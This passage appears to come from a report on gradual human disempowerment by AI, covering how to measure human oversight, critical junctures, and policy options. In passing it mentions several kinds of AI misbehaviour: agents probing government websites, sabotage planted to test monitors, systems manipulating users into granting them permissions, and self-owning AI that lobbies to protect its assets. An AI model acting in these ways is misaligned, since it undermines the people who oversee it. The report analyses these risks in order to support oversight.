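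People couldn't have checked every decision, since a billion decisions at one second each would keep about 1,650 people busy for a full working month. Human oversight therefore depends on whether the automated monitors pass the right 50 cases to people. A low blocking rate doesn't show whether they do, because it could mean that the agents seldom try anything dangerous or that the monitors seldom detect it.

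Human review can also become the slowest step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened with code at Anthropic. If the company responds by spending less time on each review, its oversight could shrink even though its formal procedure stays the same.

### Override rates, decision times and planted errors

RAND's count of people in decisive coalitions shows how many are entitled to decide, but not whether they exercise any judgment. Boudreaux suggests recording how often people override AI and how long they have to decide. These measures are better evidence of judgment, but both are easy to misread.

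Suppose two doctors each review 1,000 AI recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 50. The first overrides 45 of the wrong ones and five that were right. The second has stopped reading and overrides at random to look diligent, which catches only two or three of the mistakes. Both have an override rate of 5%, so the rate doesn't show which doctor is checking the AI's work. The first doctor's rate would also fall if the AI improved, even if that doctor worked as before.

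The time allowed for review is a better guide to human influence at the extremes. Nobody can check a complicated scan in two seconds, so a hospital that allows only that long has no real review. But a doctor who has five minutes may not spend them on the scan.

The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. The forum post recommends this as a way to expose people who rubber-stamp AI decisions. In the example, 20 planted errors would almost certainly distinguish the two doctors. The test would be less useful for certifying that a doctor is good, since one who caught all 20 might still miss up to about 14% of errors in the long run.

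In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 images. The least experienced doctors gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%. The doctors had to choose an exact category, so a wrong answer didn't always mean a missed cancer, and doctors may perform differently in a working clinic. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a qualified person can look at every case and miss most of the AI's mistakes.

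A hospital could run such tests during normal work if it removed each planted error before it affected a patient. The results would probably make the staff look more vigilant than they usually are, because they pay more attention when they expect a test. Chan and colleagues suggest a version for AI companies, which would instruct an AI to sabotage an experiment in a closed copy of their systems and record how often a person or an automated monitor detected it. That would show whether the monitors can catch sabotage, but not how often an AI would attempt it unprompted.

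Tests that use planted errors can also miss failures in the institution around the reviewer. As another comment on the forum post points out, staff may spot a problem and keep quiet because they fear legal liability, or report it and get a slow response. A full test would track each planted error until somebody corrected it.

### Proposed indexes and dashboards

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes combining many indicators into one index of how power over AI is divided among groups such as technology companies, governments and the public. The paper sets out the concepts behind the index and recommends that a panel of experts choose the indicators, so the index has no values yet. It would cover only the power of people and organisations, defined as the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. It could therefore show companies gaining power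 while the public loses it, but it might miss a loss of power from which no human group gains, as when competing firms all hand their decisions to AI.

AHA Labs' *Protect Decisions that are Yours to Make*, a research plan, divides the loss of influence into three parts: people can't follow how decisions are made, can't make them without AI, or can make them but no longer affect what happens. The project would combine tests of how often AI models fail under conditions such as time pressure with diaries of how people use them. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, collects indicators for the economy, culture and society.

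People can lose influence in one domain and keep it in another, so a dashboard of indicators is more suitable than a single score. But a dashboard can't make up for missing data, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that the systems for collecting data on AI's effects are struggling to keep up with the technology.

### Indicators by domain

For each domain, the table below lists a sign that people have lost influence and a result that would be evidence against such a loss. AI use could increase in either case.

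| Domain | Movement towards loss | Evidence against loss | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | More users adopt false beliefs, or act on AI advice and regret it, than similar people without AI | Users make decisions they still endorse months later | One large study of one company's product, with AI ratings and no follow-up |
| Work and income | Labour's share of income falls for years as firms automate | The share holds steady while AI use grows | Good long-run figures, but they give late warning and don't identify the cause |
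| Company decisions | Managers can't explain or change what AI decides | Managers often change AI decisions, and the changes improve results | Regular surveys of AI use, but no count of decisions |
| Culture | People can't easily find or spread work that AI didn't write or select | Readers choose AI-made work and can readily switch | Rough estimates of what AI writes, and little on what people read |
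| Law | Legislators pass AI drafts unchanged and can't explain them | Legislators amend or reject AI drafts as often as human ones | Isolated cases and guesses from writing style |
| AI research | AI leads more of the work while reviewers catch fewer defects | AI leads more of the work and reviewers catch as many as before | Detailed figures on AI's share from one company, which rated itself |
| Human review | Reviewers miss more planted errors or have less time for each case | Reviewers catch planted errors, and someone corrects them promptly | Useful experiments, but few results from normal work |
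| Ability to go back | Staff take longer to recover from each AI outage | Staff regularly do the work well without AI | Some studies of individual skills, almost nothing on whole institutions |

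## Choosing where and when to intervene

Suppose a health minister has to decide this year whether to keep paying for the country's last training course for radiologists. As long as the course runs, her successors can still choose to stop using AI to read scans. Her choice may shape radiology more than anything the ministry does in the twenty years before or after.

### What makes a moment critical

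Political scientists call such a period a critical juncture. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines it as a relatively short time in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. The period only has to be short compared with its effects, so a decade can qualify if its effects last a century. A juncture is critical only for a particular institution, so the year that decides the future of radiology may be an ordinary one for the courts.

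A critical juncture doesn't have to end in change. If the minister seriously considers closing the course and narrowly decides against it, the decision was still critical. Capoccia and Kelemen call such cases near misses, and warn that researchers who study only the cases that ended in change will misjudge what caused it.

They also distinguish critical junctures from tipping points. When a cause builds up over decades, the outcome becomes steadily more likely, and no short period stands out as the time to act. Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as this kind of slow accumulation, which makes it hard to find critical junctures in it. Nobody decides for a whole country that its officials will start asking AI for advice, for example. The best candidates for critical junctures are the separate, datable decisions that powerful people make along the way, such as closing a course,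 arming a drone unit or letting software own a company.

Capoccia and Kelemen give an example of how much such decisions can matter. In much of Europe, politics determined which side of the road people drive on. Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it from Belgium to Poland. An economist had instead imagined drivers on an island settling on one side through a series of small chance events.

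They also suggest a way to score how critical a juncture was:

score = (P₂ − P₁) ÷ (1 − ln P₂) × ln(T₂ ÷ T₁)

P₁ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₂ is its probability afterwards. T₁ is how long the juncture lasted, and T₂ is the time from its end to the outcome. Suppose a one-year decision raises the chance that a country loses its radiologists from 10% to 60%, and the loss happens fifteen years later. That decision scores about 0.9. A one-day decision that raises the chance from 90% to 95%, ten days before the loss, scores about 0.1. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula as an aid to thinking and don't expect historians to calculate scores.

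The main criticism of the idea is that nobody knows these probabilities at the time. Callen, Levy and colleagues note in *Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold* that most empirical work examines critical junctures only in retrospect. One remedy is to ask people what they expect. The blog post *Spotting Social Change In Real Time* explains that a political system is probably stable if most people agree on how it will choose its rulers in five years, while disagreement may signal a juncture. In Afghanistan, a NATO survey asked 11,500 people every quarter whether the army would defeat the Taliban. In 2008, only 40% thought it would.

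A government could similarly ask its officials who will decide asylum claims in five years. If they disagree, the outcome may still be open, but their answers wouldn't show for how long. In Afghanistan, the Taliban didn't retake power until 2021. Agreement could also be misleading, because people who lose influence gradually may all wrongly expect to stay in charge.

### The Collingridge dilemma

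In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes it hard to choose when to intervene. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a hospital that has just bought an AI system to read scans can easily return it, but can't foresee how ten years of use will affect its staff. After ten years, the hospital may be unable to stop using the system easily because it no longer has staff who can read the scans.

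AI might make the second half of the dilemma worse by weakening the institutions that would have to respond. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) describes how a million coherent, legitimate AI-written submissions could overwhelm an agency that has to read them. If a government waits for clear evidence before intervening, it might by then have more evidence than it can process.

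### When acting early pays

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 now and always works, while repairing the damage later costs 20. If the chance of needing the repair is 10%, waiting costs 2 on average, twice as much as the safeguard. Acting early is cheaper on average whenever the chance is above 5%.

That threshold rises if the safeguard is unreliable or the damage is far off. A safeguard that prevents the damage only half the time is worth its price if the chance of damage is above 10%, and one that works a quarter of the time needs a chance above 20%. If the repair bill comes in twenty years and people discount the future by 3% a year, the bill counts today as only 11 times the safeguard's price, and the threshold for a perfect safeguard rises to 9%.

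False alarms complicate the choice further. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to read scans and 20 of them will eventually need the repair. Each hospital has only a 2% chance of needing it, so it isn't worth protecting them all. A warning sign could pick out the hospitals most at risk. The table is based on a hypothetical sign that appears in 16 of the 20 hospitals that will need the repair, and also in some that won't.

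| Policy | Cost of safeguards | Cost of repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hospital acts | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Every hospital acts | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Hospitals act on a sign with 10% false alarms | 114 | 80 | 194 |
| The same, but the safeguard works half the time | 114 | 240 | 354 |
| Hospitals act on a sign with 40% false alarms | 408 | 80 | 488 |

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, acting on the sign halves the total cost, even though six out of seven alarms are false. At 40%, the hospitals would do better to ignore the sign. Frequent false alarms may also lead people to stop responding to true ones, an effect the table leaves out.

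Waiting is sometimes the best policy. Suppose the hospital has a 10% chance of needing the safeguard and will know for certain in a year. The safeguard costs 1 now and will cost 2 then, so waiting costs 0.2 on average. But the information has to arrive before the price jumps. If the last person able to teach the course retires this summer, a year is too long. Collingridge recommended choosing options that people can cheaply correct later, such as keeping the last teacher employed for another year.

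The people who pay for a safeguard may not be the ones who benefit. If a safeguard costs 1 and prevents damage that would cost 20 to repair, a hospital that would bear only a tenth of the repair bill saves 2. It therefore has reason to act only if the chance of damage is above 50%, while the public would want it to act at 5%.

### How strong is the research feedback loop?

The point at which AI does most AI research could have the widest effects of any candidate for intervention, because faster progress would leave less time for every other decision. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a feedback loop in which more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which in turn make AI more capable. In their model, this loop can speed up progress without more researchers or computing power if the product of three quantities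 is greater than 1: how much algorithms improve with extra research effort, how much more capable AI adds to research effort, and how much better algorithms add to AI capability.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate from engineers' reports that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since companies launched coding agents, and they say this figure has been rising.

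A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. A gain of 9% is three-fifths of the required 15%. In a simple version of the model with a loop of constant strength, each improvement leads to a further 0.6 of an improvement, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. At 12%, the total would be five times the original. So a government that waited for the threshold before intervening would miss much of the acceleration.

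The 9% figure is uncertain. Technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for one of its models. Cunningham and colleagues say these figures are hard to interpret, and they found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI to do research. The loop could also weaken if experiments need more chips than companies can buy, or if AI speeds up only some parts of the research, in which case the speedup would be temporary.

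Some obvious warning signs of AI self-improvement could fail. AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work, in which case wages and economic growth would look normal. Counting human researchers could mislead too. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the loop in which AI improves AI can be largely closed while many people still take part, as long as they evaluate and use AI's contributions efficiently. Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads doesn't measure the strength of this loop either. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI. Publishing this would take little effort, though companies may not want rivals to see the figures.

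### Four other candidates

Automated security forces would remove the soldiers and police officers who might refuse an unlawful order. The critical decision comes when a government first commissions a force that can act without them. If that decision goes wrong, it may be impossible to reverse, because anyone trying to take the weapons back would have to defeat whoever controls them. The harder the damage is to repair, the lower the probability at which a safeguard is justified in advance. If repair would take 1,000 times the resources of the safeguard, rather than 20 times, the safeguard is justified when the probability of needing that repair is only 0.1%, rather than 5%.

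As a safeguard, governments could require a person's consent for every use of force, but they will hesitate if they can't check that their rivals do the same. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this problem with checking compliance with nuclear treaties. Two Russian missiles looked identical from outside, but only one was banned, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement exists for the behaviour of military software. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and suggest that countries start with confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military AI without agreeing to limits.

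A government's declining dependence on wage taxes is a weaker candidate. If these taxes provide half of a country's revenue and their share falls by one percentage point a year, the government will need them for another fifty years, and no single year will be decisive. Capoccia and Kelemen exclude cumulative changes of this kind. The decisive choices may be about something else, such as whether to strengthen courts and voting rights while workers still have leverage.

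AI ownership of assets is closer to a true juncture, since a legislature or a court could settle it in one decision. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. Such systems could invest their profits, hire people and pay for lobbying to protect their property. A legislature could forbid this with little disruption before anybody depends on it. A ban would be easy to evade, though, because a company that leaves every decision to AI is in much the same position even if it still has human shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision, which would reveal both self-owning systems and companies run entirely by AI.

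The final candidate is when an institution retires its last manual fallback, meaning the staff, equipment and procedures that allow it to work without AI. This decision has a known date, the people responsible are easy to identify, and the safeguard is cheap.

| Juncture | Influence lost | Warning sign | Available action | Cost of acting | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most AI research | People everywhere have less time to respond | Each gain in capability adds more to research productivity | Publish the key figures, and slow down as the loop strengthens | Later benefits, and rivals may overtake | Good while people can still judge the research |
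| Security forces become automated | Citizens lose the protection of officers who might refuse orders | More units can use force with nobody able to refuse | Require a person's consent to use force | Slower reactions and possible military weakness | Very poor if those in control resist |
| Public revenue stops depending on wages | Workers lose leverage over the state | Taxes on wages provide a shrinking share | Strengthen political rights early, and share AI income | Higher taxes and less investment | Laws can change, but the lost jobs may not return |
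| AI owns assets | People command a smaller share of resources | AI spends more without supervision | Ban or cap ownership before it spreads | Some lost business | Good at first, poor once the owners can lobby |
| The last manual fallback retires | Staff and the public lose their alternative to AI | The last course closes, or staff fail tests without AI | Keep training people, and test them | Salaries and some slower work | Good while teachers remain |

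Fallback capacity looks like the best option because it requires few resources and protects against many different failures. The case for acting early is strongest for security forces, even if a disaster is unlikely. Research feedback could matter more than either, but the estimates for it are the least certain.

### What the main proposals would achieve

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. Requiring a human majority may not be enough. If people held five of the nine seats on the hospital board and each of their votes was a coin toss, as assumed earlier, four AI members who voted together would still get their way 97% of the time. A better rule would require at least three human votes to pass any motion. The AI members would then pass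 only half of the motions they supported. They could still block 97% of the motions they opposed, so the rule would help prevent unwanted changes but not deadlock. Neither rule would help if the human members simply followed their AI advisers.

The same researchers suggest that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping expertise, institutional knowledge and a working way for people to deliberate. A hospital with 20 radiologists could have each of them spend a tenth of the week reading scans without AI. This would cost about two salaries, and the hospital would learn every month whether they could still do it. Tests are more useful than written plans, which can go out of date without anyone noticing. But a fallback that works for two days might fail after two months, and a company whose rivals don't pay for such tests would be tempted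 to cut them.

Limits on permissions are also easy to introduce. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, a principle that computer security specialists call least privilege. For example, a hospital could let its AI prepare drug orders but not send them. They also recommend that organisations ask what else a system could do with each resource it can reach. These limits reduce the damage a single failure can do, and a hospital can adopt them without waiting for others. They are less effective against gradual disempowerment, because an AI system that stays within its permissions can still replace the people who used to do the work. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions.

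Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on AI revenue, both to give people an income and to subsidise human participation in important sectors. Payments to people who no longer work relieve poverty, but they make the state responsible for protecting people. Subsidies for human nurses, judges or teachers keep some institutions dependent on people. In either case, the state would come to rely on the tax and might become reluctant to restrict the industry that pays it.

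Slower development is the only one of these proposals that would give people more time in every area. Wages would have longer to adjust, schools could keep training experts, and researchers could study one generation of AI before the next arrived. It also has the largest downside, since it would delay medical advances and other benefits as well as harms. Its effect would depend on what the slowdown restricts. Limits on chips would work well if experiments with large amounts of computing power are the main bottleneck in AI research, but less well if AI can find better algorithms with little computing power.

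A conditional rule could avoid some of that burden. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend safety thresholds triggered by AI capabilities. A legislature could, for example, decide now that extra oversight will begin when the gain in research productivity reaches 12% per index point. The rule would impose almost no burden if progress stalled, and the legislature wouldn't have to predict a date. But companies would have an incentive to make the measurement look low, and the legislature could repeal the rule just as it began to matter.

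### Why limits may only buy time

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. Their first reason is that limits reduce the value gained from AI, and the more value is lost, the greater the incentive to evade them. A rule that a person must approve every loan costs a bank little while its staff are nearly as good as AI. If AI later becomes a hundred times faster, the bank might lose most of its business by following the same rule. It could then comply on paper by paying someone to click "approve" all day.

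The other problem is that a country that restricts AI alone can fall behind. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size. One restricts AI and grows by 2% a year, and the other doesn't and grows by 5%. After twenty years the second economy is nearly 80% larger, with more money for weapons, research and foreign influence. The most powerful countries might then be those whose citizens have the least influence. A country that foresees this may decide not to restrict AI, even if its citizens would prefer every country to restrict it.

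These arguments are strongest against broad and expensive limits. A hospital that spends two salaries on practice won't go bankrupt, and may gain an advantage when its rivals' AI fails. A stopgap can also be worthwhile if each year of it costs, say, a twentieth as much as the repair it postpones, because it could give people several years to find something better. Kulveit and colleagues call such limits potentially important steps towards more robust solutions, though they say nobody yet has a convincing picture of what those solutions would be.

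### Laws, accords and pauses by October 2026

The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring human oversight by law. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that its AI Act is binding and requires oversight of high-risk systems. They add that, like most existing rules, it deals mainly with particular uses rather than the combined effect of many systems. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so hospitals and employers will have to wait for much of this oversight, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives organisations time to prepare, but they will also delegate more to AI in the meantime.

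California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI must identify, respond to and report, as Stix and colleagues describe. Nationally, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An auditor might find a dangerous weakness in a company's systems, but wouldn't stop that company's customers from replacing their staff with AI.

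Companies have also paused some of their own work. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August 2026. In September, it paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). These pauses are evidence that a leading company can stop at short notice and at its own expense. But they came only after incidents, and OpenAI alone decides when they end.

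Anthropic's policy illustrates the problem of acting alone. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Only an agreement that covers its rivals would remove this competitive reason to continue. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but a dialogue falls far short of limits that each side can check.

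### The case for accepting some loss of control

Almost everyone accepts some loss of human control. Drivers, for example, are safer because they let anti-lock brakes override how they press the pedal. Some people argue that humanity could even lose most of its influence without a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society that benevolent AI systems manage. People might also one day choose to leave the future to AI systems they consider worthy descendants.

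One argument for this view compares humanity to the old aristocracy. Aristocrats lost much of their influence in the industrial revolution, but many stayed comfortable and most other people eventually became better off. People could likewise own a small share of a much richer world. If human wealth grew by 2% a year and total wealth by 10%, people who started with everything would own only about 2% of all wealth after fifty years, but they would be 2.7 times as rich as before. The law could protect them, as it protects each person today from the far greater combined strength of everyone else.

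The comparison has a weak point. Laws protect individuals partly because the people who make and enforce them need the same protection. Powerful AI systems might not need that protection, and might gain little from trading with people who can offer only property.

Another argument is that keeping all power in human hands forever might be unjust to AI systems if they can have experiences that matter morally, as it was unjust for aristocrats to rule everyone else. Nobody knows whether AI systems have such experiences. That uncertainty is a reason not to treat permanent human control as the only acceptable outcome, but also a reason to avoid an irreversible handover, since people might give up the future to systems that feel nothing. 80,000 Hours is particularly worried that humanity could hand over control unintentionally, in a way few people would endorse.

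People on both sides could therefore support measures that keep the choice open. A society that can still run its hospitals and courts without AI can decide to hand over more later, when it understands AI better. The two sides would still disagree about slowing AI development, because patients may die waiting for a treatment that faster progress would have produced. They would also disagree about permanently banning AI systems from owning property, because that would settle in advance what AI systems deserve.
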